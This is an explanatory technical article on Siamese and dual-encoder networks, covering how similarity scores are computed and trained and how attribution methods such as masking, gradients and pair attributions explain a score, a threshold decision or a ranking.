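# Explaining Siamese networks: how to account for the similarity score of a pair

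## How a Siamese network scores a pair

A Siamese network is a neural network that takes two inputs, such as two photographs of faces, and returns a similarity score, a number that measures how alike they are. It uses the same weights (the values learned in training) to turn each input into a list of numbers, then compares the two lists. Engineers use Siamese networks to check signatures and faces, to search documents by meaning, and to recognise a new kind of object from one example. Explaining the score means finding which parts or properties of the two inputs made it high or low, and that depends on how the network computes it.

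### From two inputs to one number

To compare two photographs, a Siamese network runs each one through the same encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called its embedding. A short formula then computes the similarity score from the two embeddings. Diagrams usually show two encoders side by side, which is where the name comes from, but they are copies of one network, and a program can run that network twice.

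Swapping A and B leaves the score unchanged because both inputs pass through the same function, as Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun (2005) pointed out in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*. The network compares the photographs only at the last step, so A's embedding is the same whatever its partner is, and a system can compute it once and store it. Storage was part of the original purpose. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) met their goal of storing a customer's signature as a vector that fit into 80 bytes on the magnetic strip of a credit card.

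### Dot product, cosine and distance

Real embeddings have a hundred entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder gives A the embedding (3, 4) and B the embedding (4, 3).

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, giving 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths. Each length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, √((3−4)² + (4−3)²) = √2, or about 1.41. Smaller distances mean more similar inputs, so systems negate the distance when they need a score that rises with similarity.

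Doubling B's embedding to (8, 6) shows how the measures differ:

| Measure | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | (3, 4) and (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 24 | 48 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 5.39 |

The new pair is more similar by the dot product, less similar by the distance, and equally similar by the cosine, because only the length of the vector has changed. Many models avoid this disagreement by rescaling every embedding to length 1. The dot product then equals the cosine, and the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. After rescaling, the first pair becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), with cosine 0.96 and squared distance 0.08. Google's face recognition system, described in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), gives every face an embedding of 128 entries and length 1, so squared distances range from 0 for identical faces to 4.

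### Learned scoring layers and unequal encoders

Some networks replace the fixed formula with a small layer of learned weights. Koch and colleagues built the best-known example in 2015 to recognise handwritten characters. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), the network takes the absolute difference between the two embeddings entry by entry, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Learning from Few Examples* (2022) describes the result as the probability that the two images belong to the same class.

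For (3, 4) and (4, 3), both differences are 1. Suppose the learned weights are −2 and −0.5, and the layer also adds a constant of 3. (Without the constant, two identical inputs would score only 0.5, the sigmoid of zero.) The sum is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.62. A pair with differences (2, 0) would score 0.27 and a pair with differences (0, 2) would score 0.88, even though the Euclidean distance is 2 for both. So the scoring layer can decide whether a pair matches, and an explanation that covers only the embeddings omits that layer's effect.

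Unlike a Siamese network, a dual encoder can process its two inputs with different weights. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for captions. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), the two encoders in text models usually share their weights, though some search systems encode the query with one network and the candidate passages with another. The comparison works as before, provided that both encoders produce vectors with the same number of entries. When the encoders differ, however, exchanging the query and passage can change the score.

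### Training on pairs and on triplets

Training needs pairs with a known answer. Bromley and colleagues set the target cosine to 1 for two genuine signatures of one person, and to −0.9 or −1 when one of the two was a forgery. Koch's network learned from a yes-or-no label for each pair. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, was binary cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability moves away from the right answer.

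The contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of a matching pair together and pushes those of a non-matching pair apart until they are at least a set margin apart. *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006) defines the loss for a matching pair at distance D as ½D². For a non-matching pair, the loss is ½(m − D)² if D is below the margin m and zero otherwise. At the example's distance of 1.41, the loss is about 1 for a matching pair and, with a margin of 2, about 0.17 for a non-matching pair. The push is needed because an encoder trained only to pull matching pairs together could reach a loss of zero by giving every input the same embedding.

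The triplet loss compares an anchor with a positive example of the same class and a negative example of another class. It is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least a set margin. Schroff and colleagues applied it to squared distances with a margin of 0.2. If the squared distance from the anchor is 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. If the distance to the negative grows to 0.7, the loss reaches zero.

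Training on triplets requires a network with three branches, again copies of one encoder. The version in Hoffer and Ailon (2014), *Deep metric learning using Triplet network*, outputs the distance from the anchor to each of the other two inputs. After training, scoring a pair doesn't require the third branch. In *Explaining Siamese networks in few-shot learning*, Fedele, Guidotti and Pedreschi (2024) explain both kinds of network by masking inputs. For the triplet network, they disregard the negative and use the distance for the remaining pair.

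Hoffer and Ailon argue for triplets on the grounds that similarity depends on context. Two people count as similar in a collection of random objects but as different in a collection of faces, so a label of "similar" or "dissimilar" makes sense only in a context. For the same reason, a cosine of 0.96 from one model is not comparable with a cosine of 0.96 from another that learned from different pairs. A triplet needs no such label, only the judgement that one example is closer than another. In their tests on handwritten digits, a simple classifier reached 99.54% accuracy on the triplet network's embeddings and 97.9% on those of a Siamese network with the same encoder. They could not get a meaningful result from the Siamese network on three harder image collections, though this may be due as much to their implementation as to the method.

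### What people do with the score

Verification compares the score with a threshold. The signature system compared a new signature's vector with a statistical summary of the signer's last six signatures and accepted it if it was close enough. Bromley and colleagues tested this on 532 genuine signatures and 424 forgeries. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the forgeries, the system accepted 95.5% of the genuine signatures. A stricter threshold would catch more forgeries but reject more genuine signatures, and the network does not determine which threshold to use.

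Face recognition raises a further difficulty because the system must handle people who enrol after training, while an ordinary classifier has one output per category and needs training examples of each. A learned similarity avoids this problem because it compares images instead of assigning them to categories. Chopra and colleagues took this approach in 2005 and tested their network on people whose pictures had not been used in training. Ten years later, FaceNet reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard test of whether two photographs show the same person.

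Retrieval needs no threshold, because the system scores a query against every stored item and returns the items in order of score. Retrieval is now a very common use of such encoders. The uses that Opitz and colleagues list are semantic search, text classification, topic modelling and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents that an embedding model has fetched.

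The score can also be used to identify classes that never occurred in training. In one-shot recognition, the system has one labelled example of each candidate class and, without changing any weights, gives the query the label of the example that scores highest. Suppose the query's embedding is (3, 4) and the examples of three classes have embeddings (4, 3), (−3, 4) and (4, −3). Their cosines with the query are 0.96, 0.28 and 0, so the query gets the first label.

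Koch and colleagues tested their 2015 Siamese network on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the network had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports that the network was wrong 8.0% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for people. It also reports an error rate of 1.5% for a later network that switches back and forth between the two images. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022), in *OmniPrint*, built a harder replacement for Omniglot because recent methods were almost perfect on it.

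The same method also works on non-image data arranged as a grid of numbers. Fedele and colleagues trained Siamese networks on spectrograms, which chart the loudness of each frequency over time. Given one recording of each of five unfamiliar speakers, a network chose the right speaker 86% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their three-branch network for bird photographs reached 72% accuracy.

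### Attribution, heat maps and baselines

An attribution is a number given to one part of an input for its contribution to the output. The parts may be pixels, patches of an image, words or stretches of a recording. A heat map shows these numbers as colours laid over the input. In the heat maps of Fedele and colleagues, red regions raise the similarity score, blue regions lower it and grey regions have little effect.

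There are two main ways to measure how much each part of the input affects the output. Masking methods, also called perturbation methods, blank out part of the input, run the network again and record how much the output changes. Gradient methods work backwards through the network from the output to calculate how sensitive it is to a very small change in each input value. Masking needs at least one run of the network per part but no access to the network's internals. Gradient methods need that access, but a single backward pass covers all the input values.

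A toy example illustrates masking and gradients. Suppose photograph A has two patches, and the left patch supplies the 3 in A's embedding (3, 4) while the right patch supplies the 4. Photograph B's embedding is fixed at (4, 3), and the score is the dot product, 24. Masking the left patch changes A's embedding to (0, 4), and masking the right patch changes it to (3, 0). In each case the score falls by 12, to 12. For the gradient method, raising the first entry of A's embedding by 0.01 raises the score by 0.04, so the gradient for that entry is 4. The gradient for the second entry is 3. Multiplying each gradient by its entry gives 4×3 = 12 and 3×4 = 12. The two methods agree here because the score is a linear function of A's embedding. Real encoders are nonlinear, so the methods can disagree widely when applied to them.

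Masking a patch means replacing it with values from a baseline, an uninformative input that represents the absence of content. The toy case used zeros. Black images are a common baseline for photographs, and padding tokens, the filler symbols that bring texts to equal length, are used for text. Fedele and colleagues filled masked regions with grey in bird photographs, white in drawn characters and −80 decibels, effectively silence, in spectrograms. No filling is entirely neutral. For example, a black patch carries more meaning in a picture of a crow than on a white page. Fedele and colleagues also warn that a masked input may be unlike anything in the network's training data, which would make the new score an unreliable guide to the original one.

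Attributions satisfy completeness if they add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. In the toy case they do, since the baseline's score is zero and 12 + 12 = 24. Masking does not guarantee completeness. With the cosine in place of the dot product, masking the left patch lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.60, and masking the right patch lowers it to 0.80. The two drops, 0.36 and 0.16, add up to 0.52, which leaves almost half of the score unaccounted for. This happens because the cosine divides by the length of A's embedding, which also changes with each masking.

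Multiplying a gradient by its input can fail in the same way. If the output is x² and x is 3, the gradient is 6 and the product is 18, twice the true output of 9. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, corrects this by averaging the gradient over many steps between the baseline and the actual input. The gradient of x² averages 3 between 0 and 3, and multiplying that by the input gives 9. Opitz and colleagues say the result accounts for the whole difference in output between the baseline and the actual input. However, completeness constrains only the total. Giving 24 to the left patch of photograph A and 0 to the right would also satisfy it, even though masking either patch lowers the dot product by 12.

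## Why explanations of class labels do not fit a pairwise score

Researchers developed masking, gradients and integrated gradients mainly to explain classifiers. Most attribution methods will also run on a Siamese network, which computes its score in nearly the same way as a classifier. But when they run on a pair, they don't show which part of one input matched which part of the other. Gradients also have a separate problem with cosine similarity. Papers on similarity often begin by ruling these methods out. *Why do These Match?* (2019), a paper on image similarity models, overstates the problem when it argues that standard methods "do not apply" because an explanation depends on both images.

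### A class score is a similarity to a fixed partner

The last layer of a typical classifier holds one learned weight vector for each class. The network scores a photograph for the class "crow" by taking the dot product of the photograph's embedding with the crow vector and adding a constant. Softmax then converts the scores for all the classes into probabilities. If the embedding is (3, 4) and the crow vector is (4, 3), the class score is 24 plus the constant. Two photographs with those embeddings also have a dot product of 24, so the crow vector plays the same role in the class score as the second photograph's embedding does in a pairwise score.

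If all vectors have the same length, moving an embedding closer to its class's vector is the same as raising their dot product, which is what classifier training does. *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* (2017) therefore adds a new class to a trained classifier by using the embedding of a new example as the class's weight vector. Calculating how crow-like a photograph is then becomes the same as calculating its similarity to one particular photograph of a crow.

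CLIP makes the same connection through text. To classify an image, it encodes the name of each class as a caption and compares the image with each caption by cosine similarity. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes this as a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates.

Class activation maps are heat maps that combine a network's last feature maps, using the weights of the chosen class. *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning* (Liao, Akpudo and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods cannot explain similarity models, which have no classifier layer to take the weights from. That is true of the software as written, but the other image in the pair can supply the weights, and the paper's own method computes them by comparing the two embeddings. *Canonical Saliency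 Maps* (2021) had already made a similar substitution for face recognition, replacing the class confidence with the cosine similarity to a stored photograph. Liao and colleagues also rule out RISE, which masks random regions of an image and records the output. But *Why do These Match?* had applied RISE to two similarity models years earlier, and RISE did best on most of that paper's measures.

### A partner that changes with every pair

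The crow vector is the same for every photograph, whereas a Siamese network gets a new partner with every pair. In the earlier example, the photograph has embedding (3, 4), and its left patch supplies the 3 and its right patch the 4. With the partner (4, 3), each patch contributes 12 to the dot product. With (5, 0), the left patch contributes 15 and the right patch nothing. With (0, 5), the left patch contributes nothing and the right patch 20. The heat map changes with the partner even though the photograph and the network stay the same. So a photograph has no fixed set of parts that matter for similarity, and an explanation of its score with one partner may be useless for the next.

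With a class label, the user also knows what the score measures. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out that each output of a classifier represents a quantity the user understands, such as a patient's risk of dying without treatment, while the entries of an embedding have no such meaning. A similarity score is between the two, because users know that a higher score means the inputs are more alike, but not in what respect. For texts, Opitz and colleagues ask whether a high score reflects shared meaning, relatedness, paraphrase, relevance or just shared words.

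For attribution, the most important difference is that the crow vector is learned in training rather than computed from a particular photograph, so it has no parts to highlight, such as a beak or a background. All the credit for a class score can therefore go to the one input. In a Siamese pair, the partner is also an input, and its patches or words contribute as much to the score as the parts of the first input.

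### The score as a sum over pairs of features

A linear encoder shows exactly how the two inputs share the credit. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from this case. The encoder multiplies an input x by a matrix W. Column i of the matrix, written W_i, is the vector that one unit of feature i adds to the embedding. The embedding of x is therefore x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 and so on, and the embedding of its partner x' is x'_1 W_1 + x'_2 W_2 and so on. Multiplying out the dot product of these two sums gives

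score = the sum over all i and j of (W_i · W_j) x_i x'_j.

Each term combines one feature of x with one feature of x'. It is large when x has feature i, x' has feature j, and the encoder turns those two features into vectors that point in similar directions. The score for a class with weight vector w, by contrast, is the sum over i of (W_i · w) x_i, plus a constant. This gives one number per feature, so an ordinary heat map can show all of it. The similarity score needs a table of numbers, called a pair attribution, with a row for each part of one input and a column for each part of the other.

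Real encoders are not linear. Eberle and colleagues use second derivatives to obtain a similar sum for networks that have no added constants and use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They call this method Hessian×Product and improve on it with BiLRP. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adapts BiLRP to the transformers used in modern text encoders.

Biases, the constants an encoder adds, introduce terms that do not come from pairs of features. Suppose an encoder adds up two features and then adds 1. For x = x' = (1, 1), both embeddings are 3 and the score is their product, 9. Multiplying out (2 + 1)(2 + 1) gives 4 from pairs of features, 2 from the features of x alone, 2 from the features of x' alone, and 1 from the constants. Opitz and colleagues write that the predictions of similarity models do not depend on individual features. That holds exactly for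 the linear encoder without biases, but in this example less than half of the score comes from pairs.

### Different networks with the same one-sided attributions

Suppose a face has two features, a hat and glasses, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Network A multiplies both features by √2, so its matrix W is √2 times the identity. Network B has W = [1 1], which adds the two features into a single number. Two people who each wear a hat and glasses have x = x' = (1, 1). Network A gives both the embedding (√2, √2), so their score is 2 + 2 = 4. Network B gives both the embedding 2, so their score is 2 × 2 = 4.

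One-sided attribution fixes the partner and distributes the score over the parts of x. With the partner at (1, 1), networks A and B both compute 2x_1 + 2x_2, so the hat and the glasses each receive 2 in both networks. A better method would not help. The two networks are now the same function of x, so masking, gradients and integrated gradients must each return the same answer for both networks. Fixing x and explaining x' gives (2, 2) again.

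Another approach treats the pair as one input with four features. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros then assigns 1 to each feature in both networks. Each feature's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the features could be added, is also 1.

The pair attributions do differ. Network C in the table has the columns (1, √2) and (1, −√2) in its matrix.

| Pair of features | Network A | Network B | Network C |
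|---|---|---|---|
| Hat with hat | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hat with glasses | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Glasses with hat | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Glasses with glasses | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Network A matches hats with hats and glasses with glasses. Network B treats hats and glasses as the same, so in effect it counts accessories. Network C raises the score for matches and lowers it for mismatches. If one person wears only a hat, x = (1, 0), and the other only glasses, x' = (0, 1), the three networks give scores of 0, 1 and −1. This difference would matter to someone choosing a network for face search, but the one-sided heat maps for the original pair are identical for all three.

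In each network, the hat's one-sided attribution is the sum of its row (2 + 0, 1 + 1 or 3 − 1). *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) states that, in general, summing the attributions to pairs recovers the attributions to single features when attributions are built up in this way. The attributions to pairs can't be recovered from those to single features, because many tables have the same row and column totals.

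Trained networks can differ in the same way. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) shows two cases where different sentence encoders give different pair attributions for the same pair of sentences, and notes that this can happen even when the encoders largely agree on the score. The two cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

### What goes wrong with gradients of the cosine

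The examples so far use the dot product. Many systems use the cosine instead, and there the plain gradient can fail even to show which parts of one input, x, mattered.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give the gradient of the cosine with respect to the first embedding in a pair. To compute it, one rescales the second embedding to length 1, removes its component along the first, and divides the remainder by the first embedding's length. If the first embedding is (3, 4) and the second is (4, 3), the rescaled vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the cosine is 0.96. The component to remove is 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.576, 0.768), which leaves (0.224, −0.168). Dividing by 5, the length of (3, 4), gives a gradient of (0.0448, −0.0336).

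If the partner is also (3, 4), removing the component along (3, 4) leaves nothing, so the gradient is zero. The gradient for the pixels is this vector carried back through the encoder, so it is zero too, whatever the encoder. Two identical photographs therefore get the highest possible score and a blank heat map, since the cosine is at its maximum and a smooth function has zero gradient there. The same happens when two different photographs have embeddings that point in the same direction, and with the negative squared distance when the two embeddings coincide. Gradients can also vanish in classifiers when an output has levelled off, but with the cosine they vanish for the pairs that match best.

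Near the maximum, the gradient is small and easy to misread. In the example, its signs mean that raising the first entry and lowering the second would bring the photograph closer to its partner. The gradient therefore shows how the two inputs still differ, while someone who asks why two faces matched usually wants to know what they have in common. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) reports that gradients taken directly from the cosine of two faces give noisy heat maps, and attributes this to derivatives that fluctuate and fade on their way back through a deep network. The shape of the cosine would add to this problem for well-matched faces.

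The size of the gradient is also a poor guide. Doubling the embedding to (6, 8) halves the gradient but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Draganov and colleagues found that networks trained on cosine similarity tend to produce shorter embeddings for inputs unlike their training data. An unusual photograph can therefore have a larger gradient with respect to its embedding than a typical one at the same cosine.

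Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives contributions of 3 × 0.0448 = 0.1344 and 4 × (−0.0336) = −0.1344, which add up to zero even though the score is 0.96. The same happens for any pair of embeddings, and the pixel contributions also add up to zero if the encoder is a ReLU network without constants. Doubling every pixel value then doubles the embedding, but the cosine doesn't depend on the embedding's length, so the score stays the same. The sum of gradient times input measures how fast the score changes under this kind of rescaling, so it must be zero.

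*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that in networks without constants, gradient times input adds up to the class score and equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. The proof covers any output that grows as the k-th power of the input's scale, where k is at least 1, provided that one divides by k. For a class score, k is 1. For the output x², k is 2, so at x = 3 one divides the gradient times input, 6 × 3 = 18, by 2 and gets the correct output of 9. The proof does not cover the cosine, for which k is 0.

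Integrated gradients does not help in this case if the baseline is a black image. An encoder without constants gives a black image an embedding of zeros, for which the cosine is undefined, as Möller and colleagues note. The gradient grows without limit as the input fades towards black. At a tenth of the original brightness, it is ten times as large. Averaging over 10 steps gives the two entries attributions of about 0.39 and −0.39, averaging over 100 steps gives 0.70 and −0.70, and more steps make them larger still. Encoders with constants usually avoid this, because they give a black image a non-zero embedding. The attributions then add up to the pair's cosine minus the black image's cosine with the same partner, and that second cosine need not be close to zero.

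A simpler fix is to treat the embedding's length as a constant, here 5, and explain only the dot product of the rescaled vectors. The contributions are then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

| Method, for a cosine of 0.96 | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times embedding | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Masking one entry at a time | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Dot product with length held constant | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

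All three rows are correct. The top row gives the effect of a small proportional change, the middle row the effect of removal, and the bottom row each entry's share of the dot product. An ordinary heat map doesn't show which of these quantities it plots, so anyone who publishes one for a cosine score should specify the quantity.

### Is one-sided attribution enough?

Opitz and colleagues conclude that first-order methods, which give one number to each feature, "do not suffice" for similarity models because these models multiply the two embeddings. Möller and colleagues had earlier made the stronger claim that such predictions cannot be attributed to individual features at all. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) write more cautiously in the summary of *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* that first-order methods give only limited insight into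 dual encoders.

Once the partner is fixed, the score is an ordinary function of one input, and any method that explains such functions can explain it. Crabbé and van der Schaar take the dot product of an input's embedding with a fixed embedding and apply an existing attribution method to the result. If that method satisfies completeness, the new attributions do too. They use the input's own embedding as the fixed one, because they want to explain a single embedding and not a pair. For an embedding of (3, 4) and a baseline score of zero, the attributions add up to 3² + 4² = 25. The same arithmetic works with a partner's embedding as the fixed one. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), likewise requires only a network that outputs a single number.

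In practice, one-sided maps are common and useful. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces heat maps of the image regions, or of the words, that affect CLIP's score for a given image and caption. If such a map highlights a watermark and the method is faithful, the watermark affected the score, which may be all a user needs to know. *Why do These Match?*, despite its opening claim, recommended something similar. It found that masking only the query generally produced better maps than masking both images. However, its test was also one-sided, since it measured how the score changed as pixels were removed from or added to the query alone.

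A one-sided map cannot show which parts of the two images were matched with each other. When the maps for two face photographs both highlight the eyes and mouth, the network may not have matched eyes with eyes and mouth with mouth, as networks A and B show, although readers will naturally assume that it did.

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of CLIP. They joined four photographs into one picture and wrote captions for one to four objects. An explanation scored well if it linked each word positively to its own photograph and negatively to the others. Random numbers would score 0.25. As the number of objects rose from one to four, Grad-ECLIP's score fell from 0.68 to 0.28 and that of Shapley values fell from 0.70 to 0.37, while the score for the pair attributions of Moeller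 and colleagues rose from 0.73 to 0.92.

The one-sided methods could hardly have scored much better, because the test measures links between words and regions, and these methods do not produce any. A heat map that highlights all the named objects equally puts a half, a third or a quarter of its weight on the right object for any given word, depending on whether there are two, three or four objects. Grad-ECLIP scored 0.45, 0.33 and 0.28. With a single object there was only one match to find, and the gap between Shapley values and the method of Moeller and colleagues was 0.03. The experiment therefore confirms on a real model what the hat-and-glasses example shows by arithmetic, but it is not evidence that one-sided maps highlight the wrong regions.

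One-sided methods can also recover the match if they run more than once. In network A, removing the hat from x lowers the score from 4 to 2. If the partner's hat is already gone, removing the hat from x leaves the score at 2. The effect of the hat in x therefore falls from 2 to 0 when the partner's hat is removed, and this difference of 2 is the table's entry for hat with hat. In network B, removing the hat from x lowers the score by 2 with the partner intact and by 1 without the partner's hat, and the difference of 1 is again the table's entry. This double difference is the score with both parts present, minus the two scores with only one removed, plus the score with both removed. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* similarly defines attribution to pairs as the result of applying an attribution method to the output of an attribution method.

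Pairs of features across the two inputs do not fully explain the score either. In a nonlinear encoder, the effect of one patch can depend on another patch of the same photograph, and constants add terms that depend on only one input. Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether explanations could find the sets of patches and words that keep CLIP's score high or lower it. The method of Moeller and colleagues did poorly on this test. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it covers only pairs of one patch and one word.

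Scoring every link between patches and tokens takes far more numbers than scoring each patch and token separately. For an image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), a pair of one-sided maps needs 226 numbers. Linking every patch to every token takes 5,880, and including the pairs within the image and within the caption raises the total to 25,425. Nobody can read that many numbers at once, so a user has to pick a word and look at its row of scores, which turns the explanation back into a heat map, now for a single word of the caption.

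## Choosing what to explain: a score, a decision or a ranking

Anyone explaining a match has to choose what to explain before choosing a method. It can be the similarity score, the decision to accept or reject the pair at a threshold, or the preference for one candidate over another. This choice changes the explanation, because the feature that contributes most to the score may have no effect on the decision or the ranking.

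### What speaks for each choice

Explaining the raw score requires only the pair. This suits a developer who wants to know what an encoder responds to, and the score is the obvious total for a complete attribution to add up to. But a score means little without a comparison. If unrelated photographs typically score 0.70 with some encoder, most of the attribution for a pair that scores 0.80 may describe what all photographs have in common.

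A traveller turned away by a passport gate wants an explanation of the decision, which depends on the threshold as well as the score. In the earlier masking example, the cosine fell from 0.96 to 0.60 without the left patch and to 0.80 without the right one. When each patch is masked alone at a threshold of 0.70, only masking the left one turns the acceptance into a rejection. At a threshold of 0.50, masking either patch alone leaves the decision unchanged. An operator who changes the threshold can therefore change the explanation without changing the network. The question can also be counterfactual, and *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) gives the example of asking how a face would need to change to no longer match.

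An "accept" or "reject" doesn't show how close the decision was. Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, add a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. They take pairs with known answers, find the proportion of same-person pairs at each distance and fit a curve to it. The gap between distance and threshold would be a poor substitute because its range can differ greatly between accepted and rejected pairs. One face model they mention has a threshold of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2, so an accepted pair can be at most about 0.2 from the threshold, while a rejected pair can be about 1.8 away.

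Preferences matter in search, where the system returns the best candidates and the user wants to know why one ranked above another. The explanation must then compare that candidate with a second one, and it depends on which second candidate is used.

### Why one candidate ranks above another

Suppose a query has the embedding (1, 1), candidate A has (3, 1) and candidate B has (3, 0), and treat each entry as one feature. The dot products are 3 + 1 = 4 for A and 3 + 0 = 3 for B, so A ranks first. The first feature contributes 3 to each score, more than the second contributes to either, but has no effect on the order.

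Writing e(q) for the embedding of q, the difference between the two scores is

s(q, A) − s(q, B) = e(q) · (e(A) − e(B)).

In the example, e(A) − e(B) is (0, 1) and the score difference is 1, all of it from the second feature. The formula holds for any encoder whose score is a dot product. When both candidates are fixed, e(A) − e(B) acts as a classifier's weight vector, so any one-sided method can show which parts of the query favoured A over B.

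For the cosine, the formula applies after rescaling every embedding to length 1. A becomes about (0.95, 0.32) and B becomes (1, 0), so the difference is about (−0.05, 0.32). The first feature now counts slightly against A, because the second takes up part of A's fixed length. Explaining the difference between the two scores also usually avoids the zero-gradient problem, because the cosine with B generally has a gradient even when the query is identical to A.

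*SkillSight* (2026) describes a similar effect in searches for documents that describe skills. Such documents share a style and structure, which raises their scores whether or not they fit the request. A document that covers the wrong operation can therefore score highly if its style resembles that of the right one.

Adding up score explanations does not remove this shared part. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) explains a ranking by summing word attributions over the top 25 documents. In the toy example, summing over A and B gives the first feature 6 and the second 1, although the second matters more to their order. *Xetrieval* (2026) lists properties that are active in both the query and a document, but a competing document may have them too. EXS, an older method that *RankSHAP* (2024) describes, also adds up attributions, but it first replaces each score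 with a yes-or-no label for whether the altered document would still rank among the top results. It therefore explains a decision, and the threshold for that decision depends on the competing documents.

In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) explain the order of a whole list directly. They mask the same features in every candidate, rank the candidates again and measure how much the order has changed. A feature's attribution is its Shapley value for that measure.

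The test case is an artificial hiring model that adds up skills, experience and grades, then multiplies the total by 0.1 if a candidate doesn't meet the job requirements. Three qualified candidates score 2.37, 2.18 and 1.67. Marking all three as unqualified cuts their scores to 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17 but leaves their order unchanged. The requirements get large Shapley values when the individual scores are explained, but a value close to zero with RankingSHAP.

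Heuss and colleagues also tested rankers trained on two standard search collections. RankingSHAP ranked the three most important features an average of 0.1 places off on one collection and 0.7 on the other. Averaging the Shapley values of the top five documents' scores ranked them 2.7 and 24.1 places off. RankingSHAP had an advantage, because the correct answer was a more thorough calculation of the quantity it estimates. The test is more useful for showing how inaccurate averaged score explanations can be. These rankers were decision trees working on prepared features, but the approach carries over to a Siamese network if one masks parts of the query. The candidates' stored embeddings stay the same, so each mask requires one run of the encoder.

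A preference may also be too erratic to be worth explaining. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) compares the scores of documents and copies edited to support the negated claim. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25, a formula based on shared words, ranked the original higher in 83% of pairs. Two neural retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, ranked it higher in about 48% to 55% of pairs, even when edits changed up to a quarter of the text. An attribution method would still assign each score gap to particular words, but those words might not matter in other pairs.

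*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) doesn't need attribution because it controls how the candidates differ. For each query, it compares a document whose opening sentence contains the answer with one whose opening sentence only names the subject, then tests whether the score gap is consistent across many such pairs. This measures the effect of one chosen property, but it can't reveal the effects of properties that weren't varied.

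### Two definitions of explainable face verification

Face recognition researchers have disagreed about what to explain. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) chose to explain a preference, using three photographs: a probe (the face to identify), a mate (the same person) and a nonmate (someone else). The explanation should highlight the regions of the probe that make it more similar to the mate and less similar to the nonmate. They included a nonmate because explanations of single pairs nearly always highlight the nose and the area around the eyes, which reveals little about how the network tells similar people apart.

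The triplet loss measures the preference for the mate over the nonmate, with the probe as the anchor. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance from the probe to the mate minus the squared distance from the probe to the nonmate equals −2 e(probe) · (e(mate) − e(nonmate)), which is the ranking formula multiplied by −2.

Explanations of a preference can also be tested against a known answer. Williford and colleagues made nonmates by digitally repainting one region of the mate, such as the nose, and kept only the cases in which the network classified the result as a new person. For one network, 543 of 3,648 triplets qualified. In these, only the repainted region can explain the preference. To score a heat map, they replaced the pixels it marked in the probe with pixels from a version of the probe repainted in the same region, then checked whether the network now identified the probe as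 the new person. When 1% of the pixels outside the region were wrongly marked, their best method succeeded in 44% of triplets and the best earlier method in 17%.

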